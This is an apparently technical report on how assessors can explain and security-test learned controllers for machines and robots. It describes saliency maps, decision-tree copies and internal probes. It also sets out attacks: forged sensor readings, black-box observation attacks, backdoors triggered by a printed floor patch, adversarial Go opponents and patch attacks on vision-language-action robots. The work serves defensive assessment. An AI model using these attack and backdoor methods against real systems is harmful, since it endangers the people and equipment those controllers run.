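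Some surprising actions work well only in simulation. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and some training runs produced a controller that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. The trick needed such precise timing that it was prone to fail on a real robot. The developers trained several controllers from different seeds, disturbed their actions with random noise and kept the one that still succeeded most often. This test predicted real-world performance well without requiring anyone to judge whether the trick looked sensible.

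If a rule-based controller contradicts its rules, something is wrong, perhaps a faulty sensor, a program error or an intruder, but an unexpected action by a learned controller may mean only that training found something the operators hadn't thought of. Suppose an attack causes one odd action a year. If a rule-based controller also produces one harmless odd action a year, an operator has to investigate only two actions to be sure of finding the attack. If a learned controller produces twenty harmless surprises a month, the operator has to investigate 241 actions a year, and will probably stop long before finishing.

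Alarms based on years of human operation have the same problem. One for unusually cold water would have gone off when Google's controller was saving energy. Engineers can widen the limits to stop such alarms, but this also gives an attacker more room to act without setting one off. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. Even expected behavior is weak evidence that a controller will keep working properly, because a network can do the expected thing for a reason that will not hold next time.

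### What counts as a faithful explanation

Explanation methods try to recover the reasons for a controller's actions. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produces those actions. An assessor can test this by changing something and checking whether the action changes as the explanation predicts. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) lists such tests among the things research on automated driving still needs.

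The underlying obstacle is that nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained controller, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a microprocessor whose workings are completely known. Even with unlimited data, the methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt an Atari games console so that researchers can apply the methods used on neural networks to it. The rebuilt console reproduces 64 games exactly, so researchers can compare an explanation with the known mechanism. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown that such comparisons are possible, but they have not yet fully evaluated the methods.

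Researchers usually settle for a weaker test, which *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. They remove the inputs that are critical according to an explanation and measure how much the controller's performance drops. A large drop supports the explanation. But removing part of an input can create a situation that never occurs in operation, and then performance may drop only because the network handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

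### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives every input a number that measures how strongly it affects the output. One method calculates the slope of the output with respect to each input. Others blur part of a camera image, or paint over an object, and measure how much the output changes. For the three-neuron network, the slope method gives distance an importance of 0.1 at 51 m and 1.6 at 49 m. Each value is correct at its own distance but not at the other, only two metres away.

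In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers that used these maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some explanations themselves, including one from Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The maps highlight gaps in the wall, and people had concluded that the agent learned to aim at them. If so, the highlighting should follow a gap when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so its strength depended on where the gap was.

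Atrey and colleagues' experiment with another game, Amidar, is closer to a security problem. The maps showed that the agent paid attention to the on-screen score. They falsified this score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map was at most 0.27. An assessor watching the maps would have seen little sign that somebody was tampering with an input, or of how much the tampering hurt performance.

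*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites studies in which many saliency maps stayed the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. A map that does not change cannot depend on what the network learned. Saliency rankings can also differ between controllers that behave the same way. 82 of the taxi controllers behaved identically on five trips, but fuel ranked as the second most important input for some and the third for others. A difference between two rankings therefore does not prove a difference in behaviour.

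Progress since 2019 has been modest. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for such agents as mainly exploratory, and identifies only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically and quantitatively. Engineers do use related methods on industrial controllers. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies one, SHAP, to the controller of a compressed-air plant. SHAP expresses each output as a sum of contributions from the individual inputs. Engineers can plot the pressure reading's contribution against the pressure itself to see whether the controller responds in a physically sensible direction.

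Such a plot can expose an absurd controller. In a security assessment, saliency is mainly useful for choosing which inputs to falsify first. A low value does not justify leaving an input untested, because that input's importance may jump at the next boundary.

### Copying the controller into a decision tree

Another approach replaces the network with something a person can read. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the inputs, such as "is the distance below 52 m?", that ends in an action. Bastani and colleagues created a method called VIPER to produce such a tree from a trained network:

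1. Run the network and record each situation together with the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Run the tree, record the situations it gets into, and add the action that the network would have chosen in each.
4. Fit a new tree to all the records, repeat, and keep the best tree.

Step 3 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake will reach situations that the network never visited. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake can greatly reduce the reward. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), the network's predicted reward in situation s minus the reward after the worst possible action. For a cruise control, a slightly wrong acceleration matters little on an open road but can cause a crash close behind a braking truck, so the tree has to match the network there.

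For the game Pong, this produced a tree of 769 nodes (questions and final actions together) that won every point, as the network did. An older method that ignored how much each mistake mattered needed 7,967 nodes. Trees are also quick to analyse. Calculating how far the inputs could move before the tree's action changed took under three seconds per situation. A verification tool working on a network for the same game took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

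The most informative result for an assessor came from a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off the walls. The tree had 31 nodes and scored perfectly over 50 games, but a solver that searched all permitted starting positions found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had other faults.

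So neither a flaw found in the tree nor a property proved about it necessarily carries over to the network. If the tree runs the machine, however, the assessor can do most of what rule-based control allows. The researchers repaired the Pong tree by adding one question at the top, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Both the repair and the proof applied to the controller they would use. If the network runs the machine, the assessor can use the tree only to find situations in which to test the network.

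### Simpler stand-ins

A decision tree used to explain a network without replacing it is one kind of surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fits both trees and linear formulas to game-playing agents. In one set of formulas, those for three agents trained by different methods use six, eight and eleven inputs. The input x₁₁ has a positive coefficient for two of the agents and a negative one for the third. The fact that a formula is easy to read does not show how much of the agent's behaviour it captures.

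Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of situations in which it agrees with the network. Maier and colleagues object that this compares the surrogate with another black box rather than with a known mechanism. Fidelity also depends on which situations the researchers sample. For example, the one-neuron controller above is a surrogate for the four-neuron one. If only one reading in a thousand falls between 46 and 50 m, its fidelity is 99.9%, yet it misses the sudden braking at 48 m. Fitting a simple model tends to smooth away rare, narrow features like this, which are the ones an attacker would most like to find.

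Assessors can learn more from a surrogate by searching for the inputs where it differs most from the network. At those inputs, either the surrogate is too crude or the network is doing something that needs an explanation. High fidelity on ordinary data supports conclusions only about ordinary operation.

### Looking inside the network

The most active line of research studies the values neurons take while the network runs. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's values from units, only a few of which can be active at once. They hope each unit will stand for one recognisable thing, which they try to identify from the scenes that activate the unit most.

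Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, did this with two driving networks. One of them gives each of many possible paths for the car separate scores for criteria such as collisions, staying on the road, progress and obeying traffic lights. Their autoencoder had 256 units, with at most 64 active at once. Several units responded to a car directly ahead and, as expected, affected the collision scores. One of these units also affected the traffic-light score, which Motzkus and Bernhard attribute to the training data, where a close car ahead often means a junction or a red light.

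An assessor can therefore test what happens at a red light with no car in front. The study also found that the traffic-light score is highest when there is no traffic light in the scene. The network therefore treats missing evidence of a violation as compliance, much as a badly wired level switch reports "not full" when its wire is cut. In the other driving network, removing the rear camera's images left the internal activity unchanged, so this network appears not to use that camera even though it is a listed input.

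To test whether the units influence driving, the researchers switched off three that seemed to have a bad effect. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the car had become more cautious. This is much better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the driving changed. However, inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so they tested a slightly different controller from the one that would drive the car. Many units had no clear meaning, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider a full understanding of them a largely open problem.

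Researchers often train a simple formula, called a probe, to read some fact from a network's internal values. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could recover the relevant information from a robot controller more than 99% of the time, but the robot still failed because the fault was in the later part of the network, which turns information into action. Finding that a controller represents an obstacle therefore doesn't show that the controller will steer around it. An intervention can check whether the robot's actions depend on an internal feature. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) does this by holding the feature at a fixed value while the robot runs.

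*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) advises against assuming that the features in robot controllers separate cleanly, because a robot can complete a task without any general understanding of it. An assessor can therefore accept a positive finding, such as the car-ahead unit, if an intervention confirms it, but can conclude little from the absence of a finding. Even if nobody has found a unit that responds to a certain forged signal, the network may still react to the signal through units that nobody has interpreted.

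### Controllers built to be readable

One response is that engineers should not put an opaque network in control. The results from Bastani and colleagues show what can be lost by using a readable replacement. The last column gives the number of leaves (endpoints) in each tree, calculated from its number of nodes.

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Endings in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 200 | 200 | 2 |
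| Pong | 21 | 21 | 385 |
| Pong, smaller tree | 21 | 20 | 64 |
| Pong, smallest tree | 21 | 0 | 16 |
| Simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 4,879 |

A tree with one question can control the cart without losing any score. The running robot's tree loses about 4% of the score, which many operators would accept, but it has 4,879 endings. If the tree is well balanced, a person can trace any single decision through about 13 questions, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of deep VIPER trees in general. Software can still check all the endings, so such a tree may suit an assessor better than an operator.

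The performance lost by using a readable tree may shrink further. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best compromise between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from a copied tree step by step and reruns the same benchmark, so an engineer can see which branches were removed and how their removal affects performance. A readable controller also need not perform worse. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites a proof that a small tree can always solve a certain class of mazes perfectly, and Kresse and colleagues report that controllers built as logic circuits perform about as well as ordinary networks on difficult simulated tasks.

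Decision trees are limited more by the inputs they need. The Pong tree takes seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle, whereas the network it copied works from the picture on the screen. A tank or a cruise control already has sensors that measure named quantities, so an assessor can reasonably ask the developer how well a tree performs before accepting a network. A car that steers by camera must first turn images into positions and speeds, which in practice takes another neural network. A readable controller will then act on the positions that network outputs, even when they are wrong.

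## Working out how the controller reacts to an attack

To assess a learned controller, the assessor starts as with a rule-based one, by listing what an attacker could change and by how much. But a learned controller has no written rules showing which command a changed input will produce, so the assessor has to search for the change that does the most harm. The worst behaviour found gives only a minimum estimate of the harm an attacker could cause, because a better search might find something worse.

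### What an attacker could touch

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter it, affect it or take data out of it. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and describes three kinds of attack on industrial AI. Poisoning corrupts the training data, evasion manipulates the inputs of the finished model, and extraction copies the model by querying it many times. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts attacks by target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions or the controller itself. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, adds language as a target.

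| What the attacker touches | Example | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | A false echo lengthens the radar distance | The sensor's physics and any plausibility checks |
| Communications | Somebody alters or delays messages on the way to the controller or the brakes | Message authentication, or else only the signal's range |
| Training data, rewards or simulator | Some recorded situations teach a harmful action | Who can write to the data and how much of it anyone checks |
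| Stored model file | Somebody replaces some of the weights | A digital signature that the machine checks on loading |
| Other agents in the scene | A driver brakes in a pattern that the network handles badly | What a vehicle can physically do |
| Text instructions | A robot treats a written sign as a command | Who can address the robot and which commands it accepts |

The model file should have its own row because checking the training data doesn't protect it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that changes the stored weights of a harmless network after training, so that the controller takes an action chosen by the attacker whenever a certain pattern appears in its input. A checksum recorded at the end of training would expose the change, unless the attacker can replace the checksum too.

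Spirito and Lamb (2023), in *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, worked through such a list for a simulated nuclear power plant. They built three learned components, each in two versions, one by hand and one with automated machine-learning software. They attacked each version through its training data, its live data and the model itself, which made 18 attacks. Neither version was inherently more secure. They rated the risks only qualitatively, by likelihood and impact, so their work is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

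The assessor also has to use facts about the system to justify the limit on each change. Software that rejects any radar distance that jumps by more than 2 m limits sudden forgeries but not slow ones. If the attacker can write messages on an unprotected network, the only limit is the largest distance the radar can report. Assessors should not choose a small limit just because their test software uses it by default, since a real attacker may be able to make far larger changes.

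### The formal model

In an observation attack, the attacker changes what the controller sees but not the plant itself. At each step, the plant is in a true state s, the attacker adds a change d, and the controller acts on the sum:

action = π(s + d), with |d| ≤ e for every input

Here π is the controller and e is the largest change allowed, which can differ from input to input. The next true state depends on s and the action, so the attack affects the plant only by causing wrong actions. The attacker knows s and picks a new d at every step.

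The attacker may want to minimise the return, which is the total reward over a run, or to break a specification. For the cruise control, the second goal means bringing the actual distance below the safe distance at any of the 50 decisions. Designers want a controller that does well against the worst attacker, which Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, write as

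max over π of (min over d of the return)

The best choice of d depends on the whole run, and the best defence may too. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that a controller that remembers earlier readings can do better under attack than one that reacts only to the latest, because it can detect patterns in the false readings. An assessor therefore can't assume that a result for a controller without memory also holds for one with memory.

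### Why small errors add up

The simplest test compares the controller's command with and without a false reading. Suppose the false reading raises the car's acceleration by 0.2 m/s². Over one decision of 0.1 seconds, this adds 0.02 m/s to the speed and moves the car an extra millimetre forward. If the attacker keeps this up for 100 decisions, the car ends up 2 m/s faster and 10 m further forward, a position error 10,000 times as large as after one decision.

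A good controller would detect the shrinking gap and correct it, but the attacker can change the false reading to hide the correction. Early errors can also bring the plant into a state where the controller is easier to mislead. In the four-neuron cruise control from the previous section, adding 2 m to a true distance of 55 m changes the command by only 0.2 m/s². Once the gap has shrunk to 48 m, the same 2 m error makes the network hold the car's speed instead of braking at 3.2 m/s², so a test at 55 m would have made this forgery look nearly harmless.

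Li and colleagues showed how large the difference can be by attacking a simulated two-legged robot, Walker2d, with several methods, all held to the same limit e.

| Attack on the robot's readings | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 4,662 |
| Random noise | 4,628 |
| Largest possible change of action at each step | 4,507 |
| Trained attacker that chooses false readings | 719 |
| Trained attacker that chooses a harmful direction for the action | 336 |

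The attack that changes the action as much as possible at each step, one decision at a time, reduces the robot's return by 3%. The trained attacker that chooses a harmful direction plans for the whole run and reduces the return by 93%. The same single-step method was much more effective on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, where it reduced the return from 5,048 to 918. An assessor can't tell in advance how effective a single-step attack will be, so a complete test has to include an attacker that plans ahead.

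### Attacking a controller without seeing inside it

Most of these attacks use the controller's weights. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the weights secret would prevent attacks. They targeted controllers whose training penalised unsafe behaviour and rewarded progress. The attacker had no access to the weights and could not try out inputs on the controller. It had only 20 recordings of safe runs and an environment in which to practise the same task.

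The researchers used this material to train one model to recognise states that the safe runs avoided, another to predict how the machine responds to actions, and a third to stand in for the unknown controller. They searched for false readings that would lead the stand-in towards unsafe states, then fed those readings to the real controller. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run at the largest change to the readings they report for each task.

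| Simulated task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car driving in a circle | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Car driving along a corridor | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone flying in a circle | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| Drone flying along a corridor | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Car on a road | 0.01 | 11.93 |

Runs last at most 300 steps in the first four tasks and 1,001 in the last. Random noise of the same size did less harm in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and limit. The median harm was about the same when the researchers used recordings of a different safe controller for the same task instead of recordings of the controller under attack.

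Much of the damage did not show in the usual performance figures. On the road task, the controller's return was 256.5 without an attack and never fell below 246.7 with one, so an operator who monitored only the return would have noticed almost nothing, even though the car was now repeatedly speeding. Counting unsafe steps can also mislead. For the circling drone, larger changes cut short as many as 94% of the runs, so the total count fell even though the share of unsafe steps rose from 9% to 26%. An assessor needs to record that share and the early endings as well as the total.

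Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the 300 steps. It never left the track in 20 runs without an attack or in five with random noise. When the attacker could use the controller's weights, the robot left the track in all five runs, so keeping the weights secret gave little protection. The samples are small. The researchers also altered the processed camera data inside the computer rather than the scene in front of the camera, so the result applies to an attacker who has already broken into the robot's perception software. Published recordings of normal driving are useful to such an attacker, so they belong on the list of things to protect.

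### Triggers planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a controller. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored controller as one that acts like a clean controller on normal inputs but switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger appears. The trigger can be a single pattern, such as a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of an image, or a sequence spread over several steps.

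Until recently, researchers had tested backdoors in controllers almost entirely in simulation, where the attacker could set every input. A real robot has sensors that the attacker doesn't control. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor on a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The attacker could alter camera images in the training data but not the laser readings. The researchers changed 5% of the training steps, choosing those with the most influence on learning, and varied the patch slightly instead of using one fixed pattern. They trained the controller in simulation, then put a printed patch on the floor in front of the real robot.

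| Controller | Reaches the goal without the patch | Obeys the attacker when it sees the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | – |
| Three earlier backdoor methods | 85.6 to 88.7% | 21.3 to 57.0% |
| New method | 89.1% | 83.5% |

The earlier methods did worse because the laser readings vary from run to run, so the patch never appears with quite the same readings twice. The new method does better, so this variation gives an assessor much less reassurance.

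Ordinary testing has little chance of finding this backdoor. An assessor would need about 3,500 runs with each controller to distinguish a success rate of 89.1% from one of 91.1% with reasonable confidence. Even then, two clean networks trained from different random seeds might differ by as much. The assessor also cannot try every trigger. A 3 × 3 patch with 256 shades of grey has about 5 × 10²¹ versions, not counting its possible positions, although a controller may respond to many similar ones. Controlling who can change the training data and the simulator, and keeping records that somebody can check afterwards, gives better protection.

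An engineer could find a hidden rule such as "turn right if this patch appears" in a rule-based controller by reading the program. In a neural network, such a rule is spread over weights that look like any others.

### Opponents that use only legal moves

An attacker may not need to alter any signal. If the controller reacts to other drivers, robots or players, one of them can learn behavior that the controller handles badly. The best-known demonstration is in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. The attacking program was generally weak at Go, but it led KataGo to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. The attacking program still won when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned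 the method and beat several programs like KataGo without a computer's help.

The original attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training. The original attacker lost every game against the improved version, but won 92% after further training against it. That training used only 8% as much computing power as the defence.

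For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time. A new variant of the attack, trained with 26% as much computation as the defender, then won 90% of its games against it, and another variant won 81% with less than 5% as much. The third defence used a different type of neural network in the program, but the attack on ring-shaped groups still worked.

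In the second defence, the final defender reduced the strongest attacker's win rate to 42% when it used a very deep search of 65,536 steps per move. But a human beginner can learn to avoid the trap after a short explanation, while the program was trained on many examples and still failed on slightly different shapes. An engineer who found such a gap in a rule-based program could write one rule for all ring-shaped groups, whereas training on examples is not guaranteed to cover anything beyond them.

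Go is also an easier case than controlling most machines. Its rules allow only a limited number of moves, and the program had trained against an opponent from the start. A driving controller trained mostly among ordinary drivers has had less preparation for a hostile one.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Some recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their cameras view open surroundings, where an attacker may be able to place an object. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two such models on 13 handling tasks with a specially textured 3 cm ball in the scene. The ball reduced the average success rate by 31 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test. The robots' paths also deviated by 19 to 27%, even in attempts that partly succeeded.

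An attacker with access to the computer can do similar damage without an object. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, slightly altered the camera images given to a related type of model, which also learns to predict how a scene will develop. They could see the model's outputs but not its weights. They did not know which movements would make a task fail, so they searched for image changes that altered the model's next movements as much as possible. The task success rate fell from 96.5% to 43.1%.

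A second source of information can help. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that checks whether the camera images fit the robot's own measurements of its position and movement, and intervenes when they do not. Under three kinds of patch attack, the robot completed 0 to 7% of its tasks without this defence and 42 to 73% with it. Engineers similarly check a suspicious radar reading against an independent measurement. The check fails if the attacker can falsify both sources or find a patch that keeps them consistent.

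### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a robot model's success rate at moving one object near another rose by 6.7 percentage points under a simple attack that calculates its image change in one step. With 60 runs per test, that is four extra successes, which could be luck. An attack that refined its change over ten steps lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. A tester who ran only the first attack would have called the model robust at this task.

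Defences can look strong for the same reason. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tested a driving controller on a simulated motorway, where a one-step attack raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. Passing the false readings through three filters and averaging the results reduced the rate to 0.09. However, the false readings were calculated for the network alone, as if the filters were not there. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation, and the 0.09 figure doesn't apply to that attacker.

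The limit e can also exclude the attacks that matter most. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes to each pixel barely alter what an image shows. A pedestrian in the road is still visible under the noise, so a defence can recover the original image by removing the noise. The paper's attack does not limit how much each pixel can change. It generates realistic false images, such as the same street without the pedestrian.

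In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, an undefended controller scores about 34 without an attack. A controller with one of the best defences still scored between 28 and 31 under the standard attacks, but only 10.6 under the new one. In a driving simulator, controllers with the two most advanced defences scored 4.8 and 6.2 under attack, compared with 40.3 for an undefended controller without an attack. The attacker in these tests knew the true state, the controller and its defences. That is a lot to know, but someone who has taken over a camera feed may know much of it and need not keep the changes small.

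Even with the right kind of attack and a fair limit, the result depends on the attack's settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against six defended controllers. The strongest 5% of combinations against one defence had little in common with the strongest 5% against another. A tester who copies the settings from another study may therefore use a weak attack without knowing it. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 trained attackers against each controller, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. This took about 8,300 processor-hours for six training methods on one simulated robot.

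One of these methods, WocaR, looks much less robust in Andam and colleagues' results than in earlier ones. On HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues measured a return of 4,723 without an attack and 2,270 under the worst of their attacks. Andam and colleagues measured 5,666 and −89. They trained their own version and left out an extra robustness term that earlier versions included, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, an assessor who had read only Li and colleagues' figures would have expected the controller to keep about half its performance under attack.

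Averages over many attackers are also misleading. In one comparison, the controller with the best average return failed catastrophically against some attackers. A real attacker needs only one method that works, so the assessor should report the worst result, or the average of the worst few per cent, along with how many attacks were tried and how they were tuned.

### What robust training buys

Robust training tries to prepare a controller for false readings. One approach, regularisation, penalises the controller during training if its action changes much when the readings move within the limit e. Another, adversarial training, has the controller practise against an attacker. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with two versions of adversarial training. Each cell gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the worst of six attacks.

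| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | Adjusted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker makes the robots much harder to disrupt, but they lose 32 to 72% of their normal performance. Li and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck in cautious, mediocre behaviour because every bolder attempt meets a devastating attack. They adjust the attacker so that it tries to change the controller's actions instead of directly minimising its return, and they mix in some ordinary training. This keeps most or all of the normal performance, but the robots still lose 34 to 64% of their return under the worst attack.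 Robust training therefore reduces the damage considerably but does not make the controller safe to leave exposed.

Adversarial training can also fail against an attack it did not prepare the controller for. Fan and colleagues tried their attack on controllers that other researchers had hardened. In the circling-car task, the training greatly reduced the harm from random noise, but their attack still caused 65 to 72 unsafe steps per run, compared with 97 for the ordinary controller. In the drone-corridor task, the three controllers hardened this way did worse than the ordinary one, with 108 to 259 unsafe steps instead of 66.

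Regularisation worked better. The best version cut the circling car's unsafe steps from 97 to 0.8, or to 7.5 if the attacker could use the controller's weights. But in the drone task, regularisation also reduced the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553.

Driving more slowly, a simpler measure, did well in the same study. Some controllers for the car in the corridor had learned to do this, with a normal return of 721 to 794 instead of 853. They had no unsafe steps until the researchers doubled the limit on false readings from 0.10 to 0.20, and then had 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster controller. This is because a car that stays well below the speed limit can make some errors without exceeding it. An assessor can ask for such a margin without understanding the network, but still has to test how much error it allows for.

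### The worst case found and the worst case possible

For the written cruise control, a hand calculation showed that no sequence of forged readings, each off by at most 10 m, could shift the gap by more than 10 m. The assessor did not have to try any sequences, because a constant 10 m error does the most harm in that loop.

A network has no such shortcut. Suppose the attacker can falsify both radar values in the cruise-control benchmark and uses only the highest and lowest values allowed. There are four choices at each of the 50 decisions, or about 10³⁰ sequences. Even a search through all of them might miss the worst attack, because the most harmful reading may lie between the extremes. In the four-neuron network, for example, suppose the true distance is 50 m and the attacker can change the reading by up to 4 m. The car brakes gently at 0.4 m/s² if the reading is 46 m and accelerates gently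 at 0.4 m/s² if it is 54 m. But a reading of 48 m makes the car brake at 3.2 m/s², which could cause the car behind to hit it.

For a network with four neurons and one input, an assessor can find this reading by calculating the command at every threshold. The real benchmark network has far too many regions for this, and each false reading also affects which region the car enters next. An attack search can find a sequence of false readings that brings the car to within, say, 38 m of its leader. To show that no permitted sequence brings it closer, the assessor needs a proof covering every false reading within the limit.

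## Working out how it reacts to faults and unfamiliar conditions

Sensors can fail, parts can wear out and roads can flood without an attack. Nobody chooses these events to do the most harm, so an assessor can start from a list of likely faults instead of searching for the worst possible input. Predicting the controller's reaction is harder because its network contains no written response to any of these faults. The assessor usually has to cause each one in a simulator or on the real machine and observe the result.

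### Frozen, missing and drifting readings

If the radar stops sending readings, a hand-written cruise control program can hold the last value for half a second, then release the accelerator and warn the driver. The benchmark network can't do this, because it needs five numbers at every step and none of them means "no reading". Other software has to supply a substitute value, and the network calculates a command from it as it would from a measurement. In the three-neuron network described earlier, a substitute of zero produces braking at 8 m/s². A substitute equal to the radar's maximum range, say 250 m, makes the car accelerate at 1 m/s² however close the next car is. The assessor therefore has to find the substitute in the surrounding code and run the network with it.

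The harm from a frozen reading depends on when it froze and what happened afterwards. Testing this takes little computation for a small controller. In the benchmark's five-second test, an assessor needs 250 runs per starting state to freeze each of the five inputs at each of the 50 decisions. Faults that last for minutes or begin in different traffic need separate runs.

An assessor who tests a controller only with random noise can easily overlook the effect of a drifting sensor. *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) tested a trained controller that had to keep a satellite's antenna pointing at the Earth to within about 10 degrees. The controller coped with random noise from the gyroscope, which measures how fast the satellite is turning, but performed badly when the gyroscope had a constant error. When the gyroscope drifted slowly, the result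 depended on the size of the drift.

A constant error adds up over many steps, while random errors largely cancel out. If a gyroscope reads zero while the satellite turns at 0.01 degrees per second, the satellite will turn 36 degrees in an hour. Engineers who write attitude controllers usually include a formula that estimates this error by comparing the gyroscope with a second sensor, such as a star camera, and subtracts it from the reading. A network may learn to do something similar, but only if it has the necessary inputs and its training included such errors.

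### Delay and memory errors

Without engine lag, the written cruise control stays stable with a delay of up to 1.4 seconds. If all its gains were four times as large, the limit would be only 0.42 seconds. A network has different gains in each of its linear regions, so it may tolerate a long delay in one region and a much shorter one in the next. An assessor can calculate the limit for a single region, but that limit applies only while the car stays in it. In practice, the assessor increases the delay in a simulator until the car starts to surge and brake. The network's computing time is part of the delay, and CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment.

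Radiation or failing hardware can also flip a single bit in the computer's memory. A weight usually takes up 32 bits, and the effect depends on which bit flips. If the weight is 0.1, flipping the last bit changes it by less than a hundred-millionth, while flipping the first bit of its exponent turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁷.

A flipped sign can be harder to notice. Suppose the weight on h₂ in the three-neuron network changes from −1.5 to +1.5. At 55 m the car behaves normally, because h₂ is off. At 49 m it accelerates at 1.4 m/s² instead of braking at 1.6 m/s². The fault therefore has no effect until the car is too close.

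A flipped bit in one of the written rule's gains could do just as much harm, but the rule has only two gains, while the benchmark network's weights and biases take up 58,272 bits. An assessor can flip each bit in turn and run a few test drives, but there are 1.7 billion pairs of bits. Designers of both kinds of controller usually rely on memory that corrects single-bit errors and on checksums that software recalculates regularly. A checksum of the stored weights doesn't cover the temporary values that the network calculates at each step.

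### A worn or altered plant

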